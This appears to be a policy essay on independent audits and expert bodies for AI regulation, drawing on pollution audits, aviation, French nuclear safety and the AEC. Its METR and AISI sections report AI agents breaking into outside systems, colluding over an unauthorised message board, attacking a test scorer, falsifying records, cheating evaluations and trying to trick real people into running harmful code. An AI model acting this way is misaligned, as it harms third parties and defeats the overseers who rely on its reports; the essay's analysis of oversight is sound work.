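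Such a watchdog can punish bad auditors, but it doesn't remove their reasons for pleasing a client. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing still had conflicts of interest after Congress created the accounting board. They also warn against auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. With so few frontier AI developers, a specialist auditor could easily exceed that. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 towards payment systems that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit.

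### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested such a system in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required outside audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed certification, which they could lose for filing false reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

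Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one would cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were apparently skipping some measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment that covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that they found to need an audit. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

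- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

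Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system to check the ordinary audits. They found that auditors often made up their results. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles from boilers, but in the repeat readings, 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

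The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the drop can't be due entirely to better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically spread around their average). The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

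The evidence on honest reporting is much stronger than the evidence on pollution. The estimated drop in pollution depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and accept a bribe as well. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would attract more business. Even the full package didn't end false reporting.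 Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily, but would struggle to copy the repeat readings. Engineers have standard ways to measure particles in a chimney, but two AI evaluators may get different results because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities, or because the company has updated the model between tests. Paying auditors to match the second team's results would also encourage them to copy that team's methods, including its mistakes.

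The Gujarat regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the study. An honest audit would probably change a company's behaviour less if the company had nothing to fear from a bad result.

### The 737 MAX

The auditors in Gujarat at least worked for separate firms. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of an aircraft manufacturer's own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing both selected and paid the employees who did this for the 737 MAX. The FAA had practical reasons for delegating. It had far fewer engineers than Boeing, and it had used some form of delegation for decades while flying became much safer.

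The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but key FAA staff didn't fully understand the change, and the agency had delegated much of the software's safety assessment to Boeing. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

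An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were good enough. Congressional investigators also found a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work delegated by the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Brundage and colleagues see the Boeing crashes as a warning against letting companies certify themselves. Boeing produced the safety evidence, and its own employees decided on the FAA's behalf whether much of it met the rules. The crashes are weaker evidence against requiring companies to prove that their products are safe. Drug companies also produce their own evidence, but FDA staff decide whether it is good enough.

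Independent auditors might not have been enough. They would have faced less pressure from Boeing, but they would still have needed to know that MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, had become more powerful. In 2020 Congress let manufacturers' employees continue to do certification work for the FAA, but required the FAA to approve each of them and made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems.

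### METR's investigation inside OpenAI

AI evaluators often refuse payment from the companies they assess but still depend on them for access. One example is METR, a non-profit in California that investigated an incident at OpenAI.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) announced that the non-profits METR and Redwood Research would assess the agents' behaviour, and that their work would inform OpenAI's technical report.

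METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by two METR employees and a Redwood researcher, who worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack that seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record.

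The investigators learned a great deal in six days, but OpenAI kept considerable control:

- It decided which dates the investigation would cover.
- Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, as were the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to fix the problems.
- It could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation.
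- It allowed METR to publish only 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had included more than 100.

METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". They also needed more than the two days OpenAI had first offered. They did not learn until their third visit that a term they had taken for a stage of a project was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had organised much of the others' work.

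METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It disclosed that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. It also worried that the investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR said these concerns had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

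Like an auditor in Gujarat before the reform, METR could lose future work if it upsets the company. There is no sign that METR falsified anything, and few auditors are as frank about the pressures on them. A central fund wouldn't solve the problem, because METR needs access more than money. It would need a legal right to investigate that the company couldn't withdraw after a critical report.

A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter suggested that the law should force companies to give this access after serious incidents if they wouldn't agree to it. METR itself wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent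 researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Outside evaluators can also compare companies that wouldn't show their systems to one another. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study that used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without people knowing. A government institute could do a similar study if the companies gave it the same access.

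### Security at outside evaluators

Every evaluator with this kind of access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) has reported two security incidents of its own.

In March 2026 a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the software turned off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker got one of the agents to reveal a key to METR's account with an AI developer, then used about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first, partly because its own tests use these models heavily. The key gave access only to publicly available models, and the developer had provided the credits for free.

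In May, attackers repeatedly searched METR's systems for weaknesses, possibly hoping to reach unreleased models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a way to query a database of unpublished test results. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but some confidential model outputs had ended up in it. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or seen any non-public data.

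METR described both incidents as near misses and has since hired a head of security. Such incidents are a drawback of using several small evaluators, because each needs security good enough for the most sensitive material it holds. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, as METR's team did when it worked at OpenAI. This lowers the risk of theft but gives the company more control over what the auditors can do.

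Tests can also go wrong at an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a third party's misconfigured test environment. However, Britain's AISI has had an accident of its own.

### Audit bills and the White House accord

American politicians have started to rely on outside auditors for AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could ignore its auditor's findings or end the arrangement, and no court could enforce the accord against it.

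California legislators introduced two bills in 2025 on outside checks of AI. SB 813, in its original form, would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct.

SB 813's original design would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, much as the plants in Gujarat could look for a lenient auditor. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a bad certifier, but only after finding out that its certificates were unreliable. Brundage and colleagues warn that almost everyone would be worse off if companies got broad legal protection in return for shallow audits.

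A government could follow the Gujarat model more closely by charging AI companies a levy, assigning auditors from an approved list and repeating a sample of the auditors' tests. For the repeat tests, it would need skilled people who didn't depend on the company or the first auditor.

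## The case for a separate expert body

A permanent public institute could employ such people. They wouldn't depend on the companies for their income, and they wouldn't help decide whether a plant may run or a product may go on sale. Supporters worry that a regulator's research suffers when it also has to make these decisions.

A nuclear regulator knows that its decisions cost money. Lorino (2024), in *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France*, puts the cost of stopping a 1,000-megawatt reactor at about €1.2 million a day. The regulator's leaders also hear from ministers who want the electricity, and they may have approved a component now under review ten years earlier. All of this may affect how closely their staff examine a weld, though it has no bearing on whether the weld is sound. Lorino argues that experts who work at some distance from the decision can study a risk more calmly,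 and that their advice then helps the regulator resist pressure.

A separate body also makes disagreement visible. If it publishes its advice and the regulator decides otherwise, anyone can see that the two differ and ask why. Inside a single agency, staff who disagree may settle the matter in a meeting, and outsiders see only the result.

France kept its nuclear safety regulator and its expert body separate for almost two decades, then merged them in 2025. The Commons committee's plan for AI would divide the work in much the same way, with AISI supplying evidence to a new regulator.

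### How ASN and IRSN divided the work

Until 2002, France's main nuclear safety experts worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which ran nuclear plants itself. The government then moved them to a new public institute, the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN). In 2006 Parliament made the regulator, the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), independent of the government. Five commissioners led it, on non-renewable six-year terms.

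When EDF, the state-owned company that runs France's power reactors, asked for permission, ASN could send IRSN a list of questions. IRSN's specialists examined EDF's case and wrote an opinion with recommendations, which ASN was free to reject. From March 2016, IRSN published these opinions on its website unless they concerned national defence.

In April 2019, for example, IRSN advised that EDF should repair eight substandard welds in the steam pipes of its new reactor at Flamanville. EDF wanted to start the reactor first and do the repairs several years later. ASN refused in June, and EDF postponed fuel loading to the end of 2022. IRSN's opinion didn't bind ASN, but ASN would have had to explain publicly if it had been more lenient than its experts advised.

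The separation was never complete. ASN had some technical experts of its own, and IRSN did much more than advise ASN. IRSN's director general, Jean-Christophe Niel, told MPs that it had 1,800 staff and spent 25–30% of its resources on supporting ASN and 40% on research (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Jean-Christophe Niel*, 2024). He said ASN took about 2,000 decisions a year, about 400 of which relied on an IRSN opinion. Niel, who had previously run ASN, added that many of the others concerned medical equipment and weren't comparable.

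Politicians sometimes gave IRSN too much credit or blame. In late 2021 EDF found cracks in safety pipes at its Civaux plant, and the problem eventually led to the shutdown of 16 reactors. At the 2024 hearing, two MPs attributed shutdowns to IRSN's advice. Niel's deputy, Karine Herviou, replied that EDF itself had decided to stop the Civaux reactors and that ASN, which had its own specialists in pressure equipment, had endorsed the inspection plan. IRSN had advised on how serious the cracks were and how to limit the risk at reactors that kept running. The episode is therefore weak evidence that France needed a separate institute to make hard decisions.

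### Why the government proposed a merger

In early 2023, to general surprise, the government proposed merging the two bodies, according to a Sénat summary. It added the plan to a bill to speed up nuclear construction. France wanted new reactors, the old ones needed reviews before they could run for longer, and start-ups were designing small reactors of many types. Ministers argued that a single organisation would handle this work more smoothly.

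The government had not done an impact study, and the law Parliament passed in June 2023 left out the merger. Parliament's science office, OPECST, then examined the idea. According to OPECST's *Examen du rapport sur le projet de réforme ASN-IRSN* (2023), the two members who led the inquiry thought the existing system had worked fairly well but still recommended a merger.

The inquiry's main finding was that ASN and IRSN staff already worked together every day, often on joint projects, so expert assessment overlapped with preparing decisions. It also noted that ASN's commissioners already decided independently of ASN's own experts, which suggested that one organisation could keep assessment and decision-making separate. The office's chairman expected the number of decisions to double or even triple within 10 or 20 years. The inquiry recommended more staff, better pay and a dedicated research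 department. It also recommended that the new authority keep publishing expert reports separately from its decisions, but at the same time, because ASN and IRSN's public communication had sometimes been muddled.

The finding that the two staffs cooperated daily is also an argument for keeping the two-body system, because separation may not have been slowing them down much. Christine Arrighi, a Green MP, asked why France needed a single body if it would go on publishing two sets of opinions. She noted that the national auditors had reported better relations between ASN and IRSN in 2018 and 2021, whereas the government had relied on a critical report from 2014. Hendrik Davi, a left-wing MP, complained that the inquiry had not properly assessed the two-body system's strengths and weaknesses. Members had received the inquiry's report about three hours before the meeting.

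Lorino adds that tests and calculations take time in any organisation, and doubts that coordination between the two bodies caused most of the delay. He also objects that the government skipped the kind of safety study nuclear operators normally do before reorganising.

Many IRSN staff opposed the merger too. Resignations rose by 40% between 2023 and 2024, though Niel thought that figure had limited importance. He thought it mattered more that 17% of those who left were managers, a higher share than in earlier years, and that IRSN had been losing experience. Between 2019 and 2023, the number of staff with a year's service doubled and the number with 15 to 19 years fell.

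### What the law changed

The National Assembly approved the merger by 260 votes to 259. The new law, which appears in the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24* (2024), created the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR). It tries to preserve the main benefits of separation inside one organisation:

- The person responsible for an expert assessment can't also be responsible for the decision, or for the draft decision that goes to the commissioners.
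- ASNR must publish its experts' findings at the same time as the decision they relate to, unless it decides otherwise, for example because of the nature of the case.
- Standing groups of outside experts advise ASNR, and it must publish their opinions.
- An unpaid scientific council evaluates its research programmes, which ASNR presents to OPECST every year.

The law leaves many details to ASNR's internal rules. It required ASNR to present the draft rules to OPECST, a safeguard that the Sénat added despite the government's reluctance.

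ASNR's *Décision n° 2025-DC-005* (2025) sets out the final rules. The official who coordinates a case discusses the questions with the lead expert, then formally sends them to the head of the relevant expert department. The experts normally answer with a written opinion. If they notice an important problem that nobody has asked about, their managers can request an assessment and, in serious cases, start one after discussing it with colleagues. Without this last rule, the officials preparing a decision could avoid an awkward answer by not asking the question.

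The separation applies within each case, so an expert on one case could still help prepare the decision on another. Herviou told MPs that ASN wanted this flexibility but IRSN's staff firmly opposed it. They thought preparing a decision, which means weighing an expert's view against other considerations, was a different job. The two sides couldn't agree in time, so ASN's commissioners decided to put the existing teams side by side at first.

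Critics focused on publication. Maxime Laisney, another left-wing MP, proposed that ASNR should publish its experts' findings before they went to the commissioners. The final law made simultaneous publication the default instead. The union federation FNEE CGT (2023) objected that the body receiving the expert advice would alone set the terms for publishing it. The association of local nuclear information committees, ANCCLI (2024), wanted a new commission to check that the internal rules were transparent enough.

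If the experts publish their advice first, the commissioners know that outsiders can compare it with their decision. Publishing the two together gives the experts and officials time to settle their differences beforehand, so the published opinion may reflect a compromise. Lorino accepts that ASNR's current leaders may have good intentions, but he worries that less scrupulous successors could use the exceptions to keep an inconvenient report secret.

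### ASNR since January 2025

ASNR opened on 1 January 2025 with more than 2,000 staff (ASNR, 2025). Niel had expected about 1,600 to come from IRSN and 500 from ASN. IRSN's military experts went to the defence ministry, and the CEA took over IRSN's supply of radiation badges for workers.

The reorganisation has been slow. Public Sénat's *Sûreté nucléaire* reports that ASNR spent its first year reorganising its support functions and only then turned to its technical teams. The scientific council was due to start work in June 2026, and ASNR expects merging its computer systems to take until the end of 2029.

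Funding is a bigger worry for research. When research shares a budget with inspections and licensing, managers under pressure can postpone an experiment more easily than a decision that a company is waiting for. ASNR's chairman, Pierre-Marie Abadie, told OPECST that the budget for running costs and investment, about €135 million excluding salaries, would fall by roughly a quarter over three years, and that the savings would come from research because ASNR can't easily cut its other costs. A separate institute can have its funding cut too, and five ministries supervised IRSN.

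ASNR has still added to its research facilities, so France now has a regulator that does critical research in-house. World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026) describes two test platforms that opened in November at Cadarache, in southern France, with €9 million from the government. One measures how pipes slow the flow of water and steam, with and without a pump. The other is for studying how steam condenses on cold walls, as it might in a small reactor in a pool. Researchers will use the results to improve computer models before companies submit their designs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had similar reasons for its AP600 tests.

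ASNR also faces the kind of decision that made people value IRSN's independence. France's 32 oldest operating reactors started up between 1978 and 1987, and EDF may want to run them for more than 60 years. According to *32 réacteurs, 60 ans* (2026), Abadie said in October 2026 that ASNR had found no obstacle that EDF lacked the means to address, but that EDF still had considerable work to do to prove its solutions would be effective. ASNR is taking public comments on its draft opinion until 2 December, and each reactor will still need its own review every ten years.

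It's too early to tell whether the merger has made French decisions faster or worse. Serious accidents are too rare to settle the question, and the old system's good record may not have been due to the separation.

### Food experts who don't decide

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is further from the decision than IRSN was. The EU created it in 2002, after mad cow disease damaged public trust in official statements about beef. EFSA assesses pesticides, additives and genetically modified crops, but the European Commission and national governments decide what to allow.

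Because EFSA publishes its opinions, anyone can see when a government departs from them. In 2008 France banned the growing of MON 810, a maize genetically modified to resist insects. EFSA concluded that France had provided no scientific evidence to justify the ban, but the French government kept defending it for years. The government may have been stricter than EFSA for reasons that EFSA had no mandate to consider, such as public opposition to modified crops.

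EFSA also differs from IRSN in that it has no laboratories and mostly reviews studies that companies have paid for. Since 2021, companies have had to notify it of new studies in advance, which makes it harder to hide bad results. When there is serious controversy, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a study to verify the evidence. Without such a study, EFSA still depends on companies' data, even though it has no stake in the final decision.

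### Accident investigators with no power to make rules

Congress set up the US National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 to investigate transport accidents. It placed the board within the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Crash investigators may have to criticise the FAA for certifying an unsafe aircraft, so Congress made the board fully independent in a 1974 law to prevent any agency from investigating itself.

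The board can demand documents and testimony, a power that METR lacked when it investigated OpenAI's agents. It publishes what it thinks caused an accident and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. The Department of Transportation has to reply to its recommendations within 90 days.

A regulator may reply to a safety recommendation without fixing the problem. In July 1996, a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 and killed all 230 people on board. That December, the National Transportation Safety Board urged the FAA to reduce the risk of explosive vapour in aircraft fuel tanks. The board's independence had protected its findings, but the FAA didn't issue a rule requiring airlines to reduce this risk until 2008, almost 12 years later.

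Investigators also have an advantage over experts judging a new product. The accident has already happened, so they know that something went wrong and can search for the cause.

### Research paid for by both sides

A separate body can be outside the government. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute, in Boston, since 1980. They needed research on vehicle exhaust that both sides would accept. Its independent board appoints one committee to select the studies and another to review the results. The institute publishes the results whether or not they suit the funders, and it doesn't recommend regulations.

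Its best-known test came after the EPA set limits on fine particles in the air in 1997. The agency had relied heavily on two long-running studies that linked these particles to early deaths. Industry critics wanted the underlying data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. The institute arranged for an independent team to examine the data privately, check the records and try other statistical methods. In 2000 the team reported that it had largely confirmed the original findings.

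Joint funding can't protect against mistakes that have nothing to do with who pays for the work. In 2002, researchers working on a large study for the institute found that the default settings in a popular statistics program had inflated their results. They had estimated that deaths rose by 0.41% for each extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. With stricter settings, the figure fell to 0.27%. Other teams had used the same program, and the institute published a set of corrected analyses in 2003.

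### The argument against separate organisations

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), by a committee of the US National Research Council, makes the classic argument against a separate expert body. Some industry groups wanted a central scientific panel to assess risks for the regulators, and Congress had asked for a study of such ideas. The committee agreed that agencies should clearly distinguish risk assessment (judging how dangerous something is) from risk management (deciding what to do about it), but it opposed putting the two tasks in separate organisations.

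The committee thought separation would make it harder for experts and regulators to talk to each other. Experts might spend two years working out whether a chemical can cause cancer, when the regulator already assumes it can and needs to know how many cases a lower limit would prevent. The experts' priorities could also diverge from the regulator's, and the extra steps would cause delays.

It also doubted that anyone could separate science from policy completely. If a chemical gives rats cancer at high doses, scientists must choose a method for estimating the risk to people at much lower doses. The evidence often can't show which method is right, and a cautious choice leads to stricter rules. A separate institute would still make such choices, but the people accountable for the decision would have less say in them.

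The committee proposed other safeguards. An agency should publish a written risk assessment before it decides what to do. It should set guidelines in advance for choosing between uncertain methods, so that nobody can pick a method to suit a particular case. Independent scientists should also review its most important assessments.

ASNR's rules follow much of this advice, particularly the discussion between officials and experts about which questions to ask. However, ASN and IRSN already talked to each other when they were separate bodies. The committee's objection applies mainly to expert bodies that have little contact with the regulator, and an agreed list of questions can solve much of that problem. The French law is also weaker on publication than the committee's proposal, because it doesn't require ASNR to release the assessment before the decision.

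### The EU's scientific panel for AI

The 60 scientists on the panel that advises the EU's AI Office must be independent of AI companies and publicly declare their interests. They can't take instructions from anyone in their work for the panel.

Their main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on the most capable models. An alert has to give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate, after informing a board of national representatives, but it doesn't have to.

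The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company when the panel needs it for its work. If the Commission decides to evaluate a model, it can appoint panel members to do so on its behalf. The panel can't demand information or open an evaluation on its own authority.

This makes the panel much weaker than IRSN, which had laboratories and hundreds of full-time researchers. The panel's members have other jobs and rely on the AI Office for administrative support. It is more like the standing expert groups that advised ASN than a research institute.

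No alert from the panel seems to have become public. The AI Office has begun to request information from companies, but it can do that without hearing from the panel. The Act's article on alerts doesn't require anyone to publish them, so if the Commission received a warning and did nothing, the public might never find out.

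## Whether running the research makes a regulator a worse judge

An agency can suppress a warning more easily when it also controls the experiment that produced it. Critics of in-house research expect an agency to grow attached to its own programme, defend the results it has paid for and resist evidence against them. They also point out that some of this research is dangerous, so a regulator that does it may cause the kind of harm it exists to prevent.

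Bias about results and loss of control over dangerous experiments are separate objections, since an agency could have either problem without the other. The best-known case of bias is the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The danger of losing control became real for Britain's AISI in July 2026.

### Accident studies at the Atomic Energy Commission

The AEC had conflicting jobs. *Controlling the Atom* (1984) recounts that Congress wanted it to promote nuclear power, but until 1975 it was also the agency mainly responsible for protecting the public from the hazards. It paid national laboratories to study how reactor accidents might happen and how bad they could be.

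In 1957 Brookhaven, one of these laboratories, estimated the harm if a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The estimate was up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The AEC published these figures and said that the experts it had polled considered such an accident extremely unlikely. Publication probably helped the industry, because Congress's atomic energy committee had asked for the study while it considered a law to limit companies' liability for accidents, and a frightening estimate showed why companies wanted that limit.

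Brookhaven repeated the study in 1964 and 1965 for the much larger reactors that companies were planning. The worst-case estimate was now about 45,000 deaths. This time the AEC didn't publish a report. It told Congress in general terms that an accident could be worse than the 1957 study had suggested, and the working papers weren't made public until 1973.

### The cooling tests and the hearings

For years, the AEC's advisory committee of reactor experts had urged the agency to test emergency cooling systems realistically. The agency had hardly begun by the time utilities were building dozens of reactors that depended on those systems. In late 1970, engineers at its testing station in Idaho tested a small model. The emergency water failed to cool the core because escaping steam swept it out through the broken pipe.

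*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account from the early 1970s that largely sides with the agency's critics, accepts that the model was unrealistic. The tests therefore didn't show that the cooling would fail in a real reactor, but they did show that the computer programs' prediction was wrong. Engineers had relied on such programs to design the real systems.

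In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for judging emergency cooling. A task force had written them in a few weeks, and they again relied on simplified computer models. Every reactor already running or awaiting a licence could meet them. Stricter rules might have forced reactors to run at lower power, and each month's delay in starting up new ones would have cost the utilities millions of dollars.

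The same month, the agency cancelled experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Fuel rods there had swelled, buckled and ruptured hundreds of degrees below the highest temperature the new rules allowed. Swollen rods can block the channels that emergency water flows through. William Cottrell, the laboratory's head of nuclear safety research, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" after the coolant escapes.

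Opponents of individual plants soon challenged the interim rules, so the AEC called a national hearing, which sat for about six months in total between January 1972 and July 1973. Ford and Kendall (1974) point out that the hearing board consisted of AEC employees. Ford and Kendall both belonged to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an MIT-based group that gave technical advice to a coalition of 60 citizens' groups.

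The AEC's leaders defended the rules, but many of its experts doubted them:

- Morris Rosen, who led the branch that assessed how safety systems would perform, had warned before the rules came out that the computer models were too uncertain to be a clear basis for licensing. The agency moved him to an advisory post as the hearings began.
- Norman Lauben had served on the task force that wrote the rules. He testified that if one variable in the models were 20% lower, cooling systems that met the rules might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said that the variable was uncertain by at least that much. The task force's chairman disagreed with Lauben but admitted that Lauben understood the subject better.
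- P. L. Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose fuel rod experiments the AEC had stopped, read out the names of 28 people who he said shared his concerns.

Much of the trouble involved Milton Shaw, whose division developed new reactors and also controlled the research on reactor safety. Curtis Haire, who managed the Idaho safety programme for a contractor, testified that Shaw's office had made his laboratory remove nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for emergency cooling. Haire thought the office wanted to avoid answering questions from the public. Shaw more or less accepted the word "censoring" but said reports should stick to facts. According to the magazine *Science*, $12 million that Congress had provided for reactor safety research between 1965 and 1968 was either used for other purposes or not spent.

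The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had asked for better tests, took no part in the rule-making hearing. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), it told the AEC's chairman that the public should get its advice only through written consensus reports. Under questioning, however, the task force's chairman admitted that the three committee members who knew most about emergency cooling had worries about the rules. A consensus report could easily have hidden their worries.

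The AEC tightened the rules at the end of 1973. Among other changes, it lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel rods' metal tubes from 2,300 °F to 2,200 °F, or about 1,200 °C. By then a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had taken safety research away from Shaw's division and pushed for much more money for the research. In 1974 Congress broke up the agency and separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion.

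### Whether research or promotion did the damage

The AEC's researchers were among the first to doubt the cooling systems, which is evidence against the idea that doing research makes people defend the technology they study. Rosen's deputy, Robert Colmar, noticed problems in February 1970, months before the Idaho tests, while correcting Westinghouse's misreading of its own computer programs.

The agency's critics also got much of their evidence from its laboratories, and their case would have been much weaker without the agency's research. The Union of Concerned Scientists had no test rigs, and its members knew little about reactor engineering when they started. One of them, the physicist Henry Kendall, used Oak Ridge's data to calculate that about 85% of the fuel rods might swell enough to block at least 70% of a cooling channel. The laboratory told the AEC that he had used the data properly.

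The agency's duty to promote nuclear power probably distorted its judgement more than running the research did. The people who played down the results were mostly managers who also had to get reactors built. Brookhaven did both of its studies for the agency, which published the one that helped the industry and held back the one that might have hurt it.

But those managers could do it because they controlled the research. Shaw's office paid for both the experiment and the report, so he could cut the experiment's funding and have the report edited. An agency with nothing to promote might be tempted to do the same if an experiment cast doubt on plants it had already licensed. A regulator that does its own research therefore needs rules to stop the people responsible for past approvals from cancelling experiments or rewriting reports.

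Congress seems to have blamed promotion too, since it gave the new regulator its own research office. By that standard, AISI's position isn't ideal because, although it has no duty to promote AI, it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which tries to attract AI companies to Britain.

The AEC's critics also needed access to its documents. The agency released many of its staff's internal memos only after its opponents threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. Once the evidence was public, people with no part in the dispute could also examine it. In *Assessment of emergency core cooling system effectiveness*, Finlayson, at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed the technical arguments using the testimony and documents from the hearings.

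### The decision behind AISI's accident

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it used to test AI models' hacking skills by having them find a protected piece of data. In 10 of 122 runs with seven models, AI agents acted against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The agents mainly tried to trick people and other AI systems into accepting or running harmful code. AISI found no evidence that they had caused real harm.

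AISI had given the agents open internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. The access was meant to let them download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Evaluators commonly tested models this way. AISI wrote that it had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models but had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

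AISI already limited internet access in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to do it. It also had some warning. In April it reported that an agent in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) had worked out which organisation was running it. On 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned actions began, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Four days is very little time to redesign a test, and cheating is much less serious than attacking strangers. Still, AISI had evidence from its own research that models might not stick to the task, and this evaluation relied on them to do so.

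AISI also made smaller mistakes. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by the intended route. But agents also attacked real targets in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### Detection, disclosure and repair

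AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then the agents had been acting outside their task, on and off, for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

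AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It had already told GitHub, where the most serious attempt took place, and contacted others affected. It also began checking old tests for similar cases. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts.

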